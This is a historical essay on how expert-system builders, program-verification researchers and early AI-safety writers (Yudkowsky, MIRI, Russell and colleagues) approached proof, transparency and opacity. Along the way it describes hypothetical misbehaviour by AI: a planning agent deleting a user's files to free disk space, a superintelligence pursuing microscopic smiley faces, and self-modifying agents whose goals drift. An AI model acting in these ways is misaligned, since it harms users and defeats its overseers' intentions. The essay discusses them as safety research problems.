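MYCIN generated its explanations in a surprisingly simple way. It kept a tree of its goals, recording the rules it had tried for each one and the clause at which any rule had failed. All the rules used the same 60 or so building blocks, each with a template for translating it into English. The rule on the screen was therefore the rule the program was running, so a physician did not have to wonder whether the explanation matched the computation.

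The feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, from the same book, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed the current rule in LISP, the project's programming language. His colleagues then realised that an English version would help physicians. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program. So the group seems to have come to value inspection through building the system, which is some evidence against the view that they chose rules because they already insisted on inspection. But they were writing about a decade later, and admitted they could not recall when the idea first came up.

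### What the readable rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the group, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules explained much less than he expected. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this reason, so a student who asked why would see only the rule again. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled writing an essay in 1975 about why this simple rule was so difficult to understand.

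Some of MYCIN's behaviour did not appear in any single rule. The program considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial because an expert had put the clauses in that order without recording why. It tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. Someone reading the rules one by one would not learn the program's diagnostic strategy, much as someone reading individual connection strengths would not learn what a network does, although the rules are far easier to start from. The MYCIN group declined requests to publish the rules for physicians and students, partly because the rules were not readable as text.

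The numbers attached to the rules caused further trouble. The strength of a rule was roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removed:

strength ≈ (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence. If a finding raises the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.6, it removes 0.4 of the original 0.8 of doubt, so the strength is 0.5. MYCIN combined two supporting rules of strengths x and y into x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules of 0.1 each give 0.19, just below the 0.2 threshold under which the program disregarded a possibility. But ten rules of 0.4 give more than 0.99, even if they all rest on the same piece of evidence. The builders acknowledged that their attempt to justify the scheme from probability theory was flawed, and that the experts' numbers reflected both how likely an infection was and how dangerous it would be to miss.

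*Major Lessons from This Work* says that no one can prove MYCIN's conclusions correct "because the heuristics carry no guarantees." Instead, the MYCIN group tested the program by giving randomly selected hard cases to it and to Stanford's specialists, junior doctors and students, then asking experts from elsewhere to rate all the recommendations. These experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's specialists. This is good evidence about cases like those in the test, but it doesn't cover careless or hostile users. When John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, the program accepted it. The planned trial on hospital wards never took place, and the group largely stopped developing the medical rules in 1978.

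Expert systems might have been easier to prove things about if they had reasoned in small steps from basic facts. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called such systems "high-road" and judged them usually too slow for large practical problems. The systems that people could use mostly relied on experts' rules of thumb, which can lead to a wrong conclusion about a patient even when the program applies them flawlessly.

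### The ONCOCIN rule checker

A program can check whether an expert system's rules contradict each other or leave gaps, even without a proof that the system's advice is right. Stanford's ONCOCIN, which advised physicians on patients in trials of cancer treatments, came with such a checker. Its rules were well suited to checking because they used definite values instead of strengths of evidence. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes how the checker worked.

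The checker first gathered all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. It listed every condition in those rules, made a table of all the combinations of the conditions' values, and filled in which rules applied to each. Two ordinary rules that gave different answers for the same combination were in conflict. If they gave the same answer, one of them was redundant. If no rule applied to a combination, a rule was probably missing.

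In the published example, seven rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan. They depend on whether the patient's blood counts are high enough for a normal dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. That makes eight combinations:

| Blood counts high enough | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since radiation | Result of the check |
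|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule 80 applies |
| No | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67 are redundant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Default rule 76 applies |
| No | Yes | No | No rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rule 82 applies |
| No | No | Yes | Rules 600 and 69 conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Default rule 76 applies |
| No | No | No | No rule |

The conflict matters medically because rule 69 reduces the dose for patients with low blood counts, while rule 600 does not. Each rule looks reasonable alone, so an expert reading them one at a time could easily miss the problem.

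While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues described these kinds of error but did not count them. They also found that a person has to judge the results, because some gaps are harmless. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the 1984 version of the paper, gives the example of pregnant men, for whom no rule is needed. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the resulting discussion led the team to reorganise several of the system's concepts.

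Other developers extended the idea. The program CHECK, described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, worked with Lockheed's expert systems and also looked for circular rules and for clauses that the system could never reach. These tools show a technical advantage of symbolic systems, because developers could search the rules for contradictions before the system ran on any patient. Such a search would make little sense for a table of connection strengths. But a set of rules with no gaps or conflicts can still give the wrong dose in every case. MYCIN's builders concluded that such logical analysis was useful but insufficient where reasoning relied on rules of thumb, and that the best test of a set of rules was how well it performed.

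### Maintaining XCON

XCON was the best-known commercial expert system of its time. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and to work out where each part should go in the cabinets. John McDermott and his associates built it at Carnegie Mellon University, where it was called R1.

According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, the version of R1 that DEC received in 1980 had about 750 rules. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. That experience taught DEC to train its maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The system later grew to 2,500 rules. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway and colleagues (1987) put the total at 6,200, about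 half of which changed every year.

That comes to around 60 changed rules a week, and each change could affect unchanged rules. Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new language, RIME, to rewrite it in. Wright (1993) later called the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

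XCON's engineers could read any of its rules, so their difficulty came largely from the system's size and the changes made to it. Its task was also more forgiving than medicine, because someone can eventually see whether the parts of a computer fit together. Its maintainers did not claim that readable rules had solved verification. On this record, the builders of expert systems do not seem to have held their own tradition to a lower standard, since they said openly what they could not guarantee.

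### The dispute over program proof

Conventional programmers also disagreed about verification. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which challenged the hope that programmers would one day routinely prove their programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in their own work, but that nobody will do this for a long, boring proof about a large program. They also pointed out that the specification of a real system can be as complicated as the program, and that real programs keep changing. XCON was an extreme case, with half its rules changing every year.

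Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop each program together with its proof, had already answered an earlier version in a note titled "On a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A calmer reply is that a machine can check a proof that no human wants to read. This works to the extent that people can trust the checking program, and neural network verifiers still sometimes give wrong answers in today's competitions. Using a small, well-studied checker greatly reduces this problem but doesn't fix a bad specification.

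The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof is about abstract objects, whereas a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show what a physical machine will do. For example, x + 1 is always greater than x for whole numbers, but on many computers, adding 1 to the largest integer the machine can store produces a negative number. A verifier can deal with this by describing the computer's arithmetic correctly and proving a more careful claim, but the new proof still assumes that the chip behaves as described. Any further proof would also rest on some assumption about the hardware.

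Ten computer scientists wrote the journal a furious letter attacking its editors for publishing the article. Others replied that few people held the view Fetzer was refuting, since specialists already understood that a proof holds only relative to a model of the machine. This was true of the specialists, but people who bought verified systems did not always understand it.

*Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie based partly on interviews, describes a dispute over whether a microprocessor had been proved correct. A British defence laboratory designed the chip, called VIPER, in the 1980s for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that it matched its specification. Other researchers found that the proof was incomplete. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 but went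 out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

All of these people worked with explicit programs or circuits that anyone with the training could read. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were not defending neural networks, which had few supporters in 1979. A researcher can therefore doubt the value of proof without favoring connectionism, and a connectionist who expresses the same doubt today may have reasons unrelated to connectionism.

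### Neural networks in safety-critical systems

Standards for safety-critical software called for evidence that was hard to produce for neural networks. DO-178B, the aviation industry's guidance from 1992, expected developers to trace each requirement to the code that met it and, for the most critical software, to test the code thoroughly. This works poorly for a neural network because its behaviour depends on its connection strengths, while the code that runs it is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a handful of inputs will exercise every line. Rule-based systems had a version of the same problem, because an inference engine is also a fairly small program whose behaviour depends on its rules. IEC 61508, a general standard from 1998, recommended against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels, with no exception for systems whose rules people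 could read.

One response was to turn a trained network into rules. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed ways of doing this in 1995, and gave safety-critical applications as one reason to do it. Some methods examine individual units. Suppose a unit switches on when 3a + 3b + 3c is greater than 5, where each input is 0 or 1. One active input gives 3 and two give 6, so the unit switches on when at least two of a, b and c are active. Other methods treat the network as a black box, run it on many inputs and fit rules to its outputs.

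The survey proposed judging the results partly by their fidelity (how closely the rules match the network) and partly by how easily people can understand them. These aims tend to conflict. A unit that needs at least 10 of its 20 inputs to be on is easy to describe in words, but writing it as separate rules of the form "if these ten are on" takes 184,756 rules. When the connection strengths are all different, there may be no short description. An engineer can shorten the list by leaving out exceptions, but then a proof about the rules is no longer a proof about the network. As Clancey had found, people can struggle to understand even rules that experts wrote by hand.

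In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York asked what a safety case for a network would have to argue. Their criteria included that the network behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs and not produce hazardous outputs. They thought test results alone made a weak argument for any of these. In later work with Jim Austin, a specialist in neural networks, they restricted the design so that engineers could read each part of the network as a rule and put limits on its output. This made the network less flexible but strengthened the safety argument.

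NASA faced a harder case because its networks learned during flight. In the early 2000s, its Intelligent Flight Control System used neural networks on a modified F-15 to help keep the aircraft controllable after damage. Engineers can test a network with fixed connection strengths before take-off, but if the network adapts after a control surface fails, the version then in use did not exist when they ran the tests.

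Researchers on the project therefore studied the learning process as well as the network. They used a method from control theory named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which looks for a quantity, rather like energy, that must keep falling. Here is a simplified example. Let e be the gap between how the aircraft moves and how it should move, and suppose that e changes at the rate −2e + d, where d is whatever the network still gets wrong. Take V = ½e² as the energy. Its rate of change is

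e × (−2e + d) = −2e² + ed

If d always stays between −0.1 and 0.1, this is negative whenever the size of e is greater than 0.05. So the gap shrinks until it is no more than 0.05, whatever the network learns. The guarantee depends on the limit on d, which someone has to justify separately. Damage to the aircraft could invalidate that limit. As further safeguards, NASA's researchers developed monitors to estimate how much to trust the network's output, and the aircraft could return to its conventional flight controls.

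The engineers who worked on these networks took their opacity seriously, even though many had spent their careers on neural networks. They did not dismiss proof, but they went ahead without a complete one. Their caution fits the view that technical facts drive opinion, but anyone would expect caution from people who have to satisfy an aviation authority.

### Perceptrons and the argument about the mind

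The two most famous clashes between the traditions were about topics other than verification. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved results about what simple networks could compute. A well-known example is that a single unit cannot compute "exactly one of x and y is true". Suppose a unit outputs yes when ax + by is greater than a threshold t. It must output yes when only x is true, so a > t, and when only y is true, so b > t. It must output no when neither is true, so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both are true.

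This is a limit on capability, and adding another layer of units to the network removes it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found that researchers on both sides knew about the extra layer, but nobody had a good way to train it. In his account, the book's theorems did not fully support the belief that it had discredited neural networks, and that belief came partly from competition between the two groups. Chauvet also sees the book as both a technical critique and a defence of symbolic thinking about the mind in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018).

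Rosenblatt came closest to raising the question of verification. In 1957 he proposed that his perceptron should depend on probabilities instead of deterministic principles, and that its reliability should come from the statistical behaviour of many parts. This is an early sign of a connectionist view that a system can be dependable even if nobody can vouch for each component. But he was explaining how a brain might work, not proposing a standard for safe machines.

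The next big argument came in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They noted that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts consist of symbols combined by rules, this is expected, because both thoughts use the same parts. They argued that a network could just as easily have one ability without the other, so connectionism does not explain why minds always seem to have both. As Chauvet recounts, they concluded that networks might at best be the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs.

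Paul Smolensky defended connectionism the same year in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*. He distinguished the knowledge people put into words and share, such as the rules in a textbook, from individual skill and intuition. He thought symbolic rules describe the first kind well, but that intuition arises from many small units whose activity does not correspond to the concepts people consciously use.

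Both positions have consequences for verification. If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, you could learn something about how a symbolic system handles a rearranged sentence by testing it on the original, but you would have to test a network on both. If Smolensky was right, people who looked inside a network for familiar concepts would often be looking for the wrong things. The dispute was about which theory explained human thought, and neither side was trying to show that a machine was safe. The papers were therefore not early statements about AI safety, although researchers who took sides in the dispute may have carried its habits of thought into later arguments.

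It is hard to establish from the archives whether they did. Published papers and standards record what people argued and what regulators required. Interviews such as Olazaran's record how participants remembered events decades later, after one side or the other had won. None of these sources can show whether Minsky's theorems led him to distrust networks or his distrust led him to look for the theorems.

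### Early work on safe agents

A few researchers did combine AI with an explicit concern for safety. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Weld and Etzioni were worried about software agents that plan their own actions. If someone asked such an agent to free up disk space, the quickest plan might be to delete the user's files.

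They proposed giving the planner conditions that it must not disturb, for example that every file either still exists or has a backup on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares the action's effects with each condition. If deleting a file would violate a condition, the agent has to look for another plan, back the file up first or refuse the request. A weaker kind of condition lets the agent disturb something temporarily if it puts everything back by the end.

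This solution is entirely symbolic, and it relies on an accurate list of what each action does. The agent protects only what someone remembered to put on the list. Weld and Etzioni presented two open problems, how to define harm and how an agent could avoid it without endless computation, and did not suggest that explicit symbols made the agents safe automatically. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to early work of this sort when he wrote about transparency in AI.

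In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory considered agents that learn. Each agent follows a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the possible moves between them. The agent improves its plan by making small changes, and a program checks the new plan against the safety requirements before the agent uses it. Since rechecking everything takes time, Gordon looked for changes that could never break a given kind of requirement.

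Removing an arrow, for example, cannot create a new route, so if the old plan could never reach a dangerous state, neither can the new one, and this doesn't need to be rechecked. But removing an arrow might eliminate the only route to the goal, so a requirement that the agent eventually finish its task does need to be rechecked. For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon developed faster methods that recheck only what the change could have affected. An agent could therefore learn and keep its proof, as long as what it learned was a plan small enough to check.

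## Published statements before language models: early safety writers on opacity and proof

Between 2001 and 2016, a small group of writers argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic unless people understood it well enough to be sure of its goals. The most influential was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and his colleagues distrusted neural networks and did much of their work in formal logic, but their writings give only limited support to the idea that they inherited their pessimism from symbolic AI. Yudkowsky criticized symbolic AI as harshly as neural networks, and he objected to any method that could produce a mind nobody understood.

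### Yudkowsky's objection to opaque designs

Yudkowsky's main early statement of the problem was the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published in a 2008 book. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) cited Rice's theorem when discussing how anyone could predict what an AI will do. The theorem rules out a general test of whether programs multiply correctly, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge to carry 30 tons, with a margin of safety, without knowing how much an arbitrary structure would carry.

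Yudkowsky complained that the people who built neural networks had not chosen designs they understood. He compared early researchers who expected a network trained by backpropagation to become intelligent with alchemists who expected a sequence of chemicals to produce gold but could not explain how it would form. He feared that later researchers would succeed in building an intelligent machine and be just as vague about why it should be friendly.

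Yudkowsky's chapter describes neural networks as opaque, meaning that the user has no idea how they reach their decisions, and as hard to make transparent. He thought safety had to be part of a design from the beginning, and that researchers who spent decades perfecting opaque methods might end up with powerful AI that they could make safe only by redoing that work. He compared this to the Y2K bug, which was expensive to fix because early programmers had not foreseen what later users would need.

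Yudkowsky's claim that networks were opaque was a reasonable description of the networks of the time and a guess about later ones. He gave no theorem or experiment to show that networks would stay opaque, and he did not discuss the methods for extracting rules from networks that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle had surveyed in 1995.

He set such a high standard because he expected AI to rewrite itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) considers a hypothetical system that makes a million changes to its own code, none of which can be allowed to have catastrophic effects. If each change independently has a chance p of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive is (1 − p)^1,000,000. With p at one in a million, that chance is only about 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires a p of about one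 in 100 million, and a tester would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure to be confident of that, so proof looks much more attractive than testing.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, not proof that everything would turn out well. Someone inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have established that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might have found that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. They thought guarantees of this kind were possible because a computer chip runs code almost perfectly deterministically.

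This argument depends on a forecast of how AI will improve, not on whether the AI is symbolic. Someone who expects gradual improvement, with people testing each version before moving to the next, can accept every step of the argument and still see much less need for proof.

Yudkowsky also held different views earlier. *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 proposal, relied heavily on a goal system that could correct its programmers' mistakes, including mistakes about its most basic goals. As a further safeguard, the AI would delay any rapid self-improvement while the programmers caught up. By 2006 he could not think of any particular proposal in it that he still considered correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

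### The tank story

The chapter illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest. It classified all 100 test photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

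The test in the story ruled out luck, since a network that was guessing would get all 100 photographs right with a probability of 1 in 2^100. But it could not reveal the mistake because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

An example shows why such mistakes are possible. There are 2^9, or 512, possible black-and-white pictures of 3 by 3 pixels. If someone labels 100 of them "tank" or "no tank", there are 2^412 ways to label the other 412, all of which agree with the examples. Which labelling a learning program adopts depends on its built-in tendencies, which may differ from those of the person who chose the labels.

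This reasoning also applies to other systems that learn from examples. A decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of simple questions, could have learned to use the weather too. But someone reading the tree might have found the question "Is the average brightness below 0.4?" and realised what had gone wrong. The story therefore illustrates both a problem with all learning from examples and the problem of opacity, and only opacity counts specifically against networks.

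The tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that it might be apocryphal and that he had found no first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, including one about pigeons that someone remembered hearing in 1984. The versions disagree about almost everything, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed.

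The tank story probably began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on such a system at Philco-Ford at about that time. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Related work from the project used a processing step that removed overall brightness, so the system may not have been able to make this mistake. Because the researchers could not publish their results, nobody corrected the rumour. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, helped spread the finished story in the early 1990s.

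The underlying problem is nevertheless real. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent, which is short of the total failure in the legend. The program was a support vector machine, a statistical method that is not a neural network, which again suggests that the problem is general.

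### Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky used the story against a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motivation. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as happiness. If so, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

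In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. Hibbard had proposed reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward, and he objected that Yudkowsky had criticised it as if it were one simple kind of network. He also found Yudkowsky's example contradictory, because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He argued that even simple networks could learn to tell them apart.

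Yudkowsky (2006) answered in an email that telling two pictures apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. A superintelligent machine would easily tell a smiley face from a human face, but it might still count both as smiles because its training examples had never included a case that separated them. A planet-sized network given the same tank photographs would have failed in the same way. Nothing in a photograph labels it as a good example, so a more intelligent system could not find that label there either.

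Yudkowsky was right that a machine's ability to draw a distinction does not determine which side of it the machine will value, though Hibbard was also right that the example proved nothing about reinforcement learning in general. By then Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, and he rejected the fixed version that Yudkowsky quoted. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions. Hibbard wanted machines to learn their values, while Yudkowsky doubted that those values could be conveyed by labelled examples or by writing them down, so neither was defending symbolic AI.

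### Transparent and opaque learning

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Yudkowsky compared different learning methods in a chapter on the ethics of AI. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to approve mortgages. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that its program never sees an applicant's race. Yet approvals for black applicants have been falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

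Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that it might be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network was judging applicants by race. An auditor inspecting a decision tree or a Bayesian network, by contrast, might discover that the program was using applicants' addresses, which can stand in for race. They were distinguishing programs by whether an auditor can state what their parts mean, not separating symbolic AI from learning, since all of these methods learn from data.

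Luke Muehlhauser quoted this comparison in 2013 in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The essay described what he called a common view, that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent, and then questioned it. On this view, neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while rules, decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret but often predict less well. Muehlhauser thought reliability should take priority over capability in systems that could do serious harm. He suggested extra work on transparent methods and on making opaque ones more transparent.

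Muehlhauser quoted people who worked on logical agents and expert systems on the advantages of logic, but for the opacity of neural networks he relied largely on people who worked with them. They included Zeshan Kurd, who had tried to make networks fit for safety-critical use, and Sebastian Nusser, whose 2009 thesis developed machine-learning methods for such uses. These researchers wanted their systems certified and had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, so he did not need to be attached to symbolic AI to believe them.

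He was also cautious about formal proof. He listed successful proofs about flight controls, pacemakers, compilers and operating system kernels, then quoted a warning from John Fox, who worked on medical AI, that such proofs are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. In one celebrated industrial project, formal methods covered only about a tenth of the system.

Muehlhauser's own questions were harder to reconcile with the common view. A set of 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is less clear whether this holds with 100,000 of each. One can query the Bayesian network for the probability of some fact, which may not be possible with the rules. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the tools for inspecting it. If better tools can make a network more transparent, its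 opacity in 2013 was partly due to the tools available then.

### Proving that a successor is safe

From about 2013, MIRI's best-known technical work concerned an agent that builds a more capable successor or rewrites itself. The agent cannot check the successor by predicting everything it will do. Yudkowsky often illustrated this with chess, where anyone who could predict a stronger player's every move could play at least as well. The agent therefore needs a general argument that covers whatever the successor decides.

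Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple case in a 2013 paper on what they called tiling agents. Suppose an agent reasons with a fixed set of axioms and rules of logic, T. It acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, with "safe" defined by a formula. It is considering a successor that would follow the same policy and also use T. The obvious argument for approving the successor has two steps:

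1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Anything provable in T is true, so the action will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by examining the successor's code. It must prove step 2 in T, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though the step seems harmless because the agent already relies on T for all its own decisions.

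Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if C is provable, then C is true". It implies that T can contain a proof of such a statement only if C itself is already provable in T. To see why, suppose that T does contain a proof of "if C is provable, then C". A technique due to the logician Kurt Gödel makes it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". The argument then goes as follows, with every step carried out in T:

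- Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then C" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
- If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
- Combining these, if L is provable, then C is provable.
- By the original supposition, if C is provable, then C. So if L is provable, then C.
- That last statement is equivalent to L, so this is a proof of L. Since L is provable, C follows.

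If C is "0 = 1", a proof in T that everything provable in T is true would lead to a proof in T that 0 = 1, which would make T worthless. For the agent, C is a statement such as "opening this valve is safe", and the agent can rely on its successor's proof of C only if it could prove C itself. There is little point in building a successor that can take only those actions its builder can already prove safe, one by one.

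One workaround is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor, for example T plus the assumption that everything provable in T is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor faces the original problem. An agent that starts with ten such assumptions, each about the system below it, runs out of them after ten generations. Removing the obstacle carelessly causes the opposite problem, in which the agent trusts its successors too much. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point and fully trusts its later versions can reason that tomorrow's version will make sure someone presses the button, so the agent has no need to press it today. Every later version can reason the same way, so none of them presses the button.

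MIRI's researchers looked for partial solutions, including a 2016 method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and can come to trust its own later judgements. (As MIRI (2025) recounts, the institute kept technical research as its main focus until about 2022.)

The approach assumed that the designer could reason about the code. Step 1 requires a proof that the successor never acts without a proof, so someone must be able to find the part of the program that enforces this. A trained network may have no such part. The designer must also write "safe" as a formula, a specification problem that arises with both rules and networks.

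MIRI's researchers used logic as a simplified setting in which it is clear what it means for one agent to trust another. They did not assume that real AI would consist of logical rules. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent with two parts, one that suggests actions and another that accepts a suggestion only with a valid proof. Only the part that checks proofs has to be transparent, so the part that suggests actions could be as opaque as a neural network.

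Connectionists were also interested in such designs. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, among existing models of safe self-modification. Its inventor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, is better known as a co-inventor of the long short-term memory network, for years one of the most successful kinds of neural network. His work on both makes it harder to treat an interest in proof as a mark of the symbolic tradition.

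MIRI also chose mathematical work for reasons unrelated to either tradition. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker says that MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and that technical problems seemed to attract very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did. An organisation that recruits mathematicians will tend to produce theorems regardless of its founders' views on neural networks.

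### The 2015 research priorities

In January 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities for making AI robust and beneficial. Russell came from the probabilistic tradition, Dewey researched the risks of advanced AI at Oxford, and Tegmark is a physicist. They gave verification its own heading under the technical priorities, alongside validity (roughly what engineers call validation), security and control.

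Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took encouragement from seL4, an operating system core whose developers had proved that it met a formal specification. But they pointed out that such proofs depend on a known machine, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only partly. They suggested proving only that the robot acts correctly given what it knows.

They thought verification would be harder still for systems that learn. Learning theory can limit the error rate of a learned program in advance, but the limits usually require far too much data. One standard result applies when a program fits all its training examples. To be 95 percent confident that it will be wrong on less than 1 percent of new examples drawn in the same way, the number of examples needed is

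n ≥ (ln H + ln 20) / 0.01

where H is the number of different programs that the method could have learned. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 versions, which gives about 2.2 billion examples. A trained network might well be accurate after far fewer, but this theorem would not guarantee it. For AI that improves itself, the list cited the same self-reference problem that MIRI was working on.

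"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treats opaque learning as a reason for more research and does not conclude that verification is hopeless. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three most prominent connectionists, signed the open letter that accompanied it. They may not have agreed with every recommendation, and they may have cared more about others than about verification. But at least in 2015, people from more than one tradition were willing to sign a letter that supported verification research.

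### Symbols or understanding

Yudkowsky was not more lenient about systems made of readable rules, as he ought to have been if he had inherited his pessimism from symbolic AI. In a mailing list message, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that "Both paradigms are flat wrong." He was 19 and still wanted people to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He had not studied AI at a university, so textbooks and supervisors, the usual ways for a research community to pass on its concerns, can explain little in his case.

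He returned to the subject in November 2008, arguing that symbolic programmers gave their symbols suggestive names and then mistook the names for knowledge. In his view, a program that contains the statement Human(Socrates) does not understand what a human is, and the person who typed it does the real thinking. He did not expect such systems to become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. He even considered a neural network easier to analyse in one respect, which a defender of the symbolic tradition would be unlikely to concede. He reasoned that more of the work happens inside the computer, where people can look at it.

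Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's views on evolved programs show more directly that neither considered explicit symbols enough. In genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that perform best. The result is ordinary code made of explicit symbols, but nobody designed it, and it is often full of irrelevant instructions. Yudkowsky rejected this method, along with neural networks, because such code might do something besides what its users asked for. Muehlhauser also classed complex evolved programs as opaque.

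Yudkowsky did not trust hand-written values either. In one of the chapter's examples, a programmer builds a favourite political system into an AI, which can then never reconsider that decision in light of its results. By 2010 he and his colleagues thought human values were too complicated to write down as a list of imperatives, and that an AI might have to learn them by observing people and asking questions.

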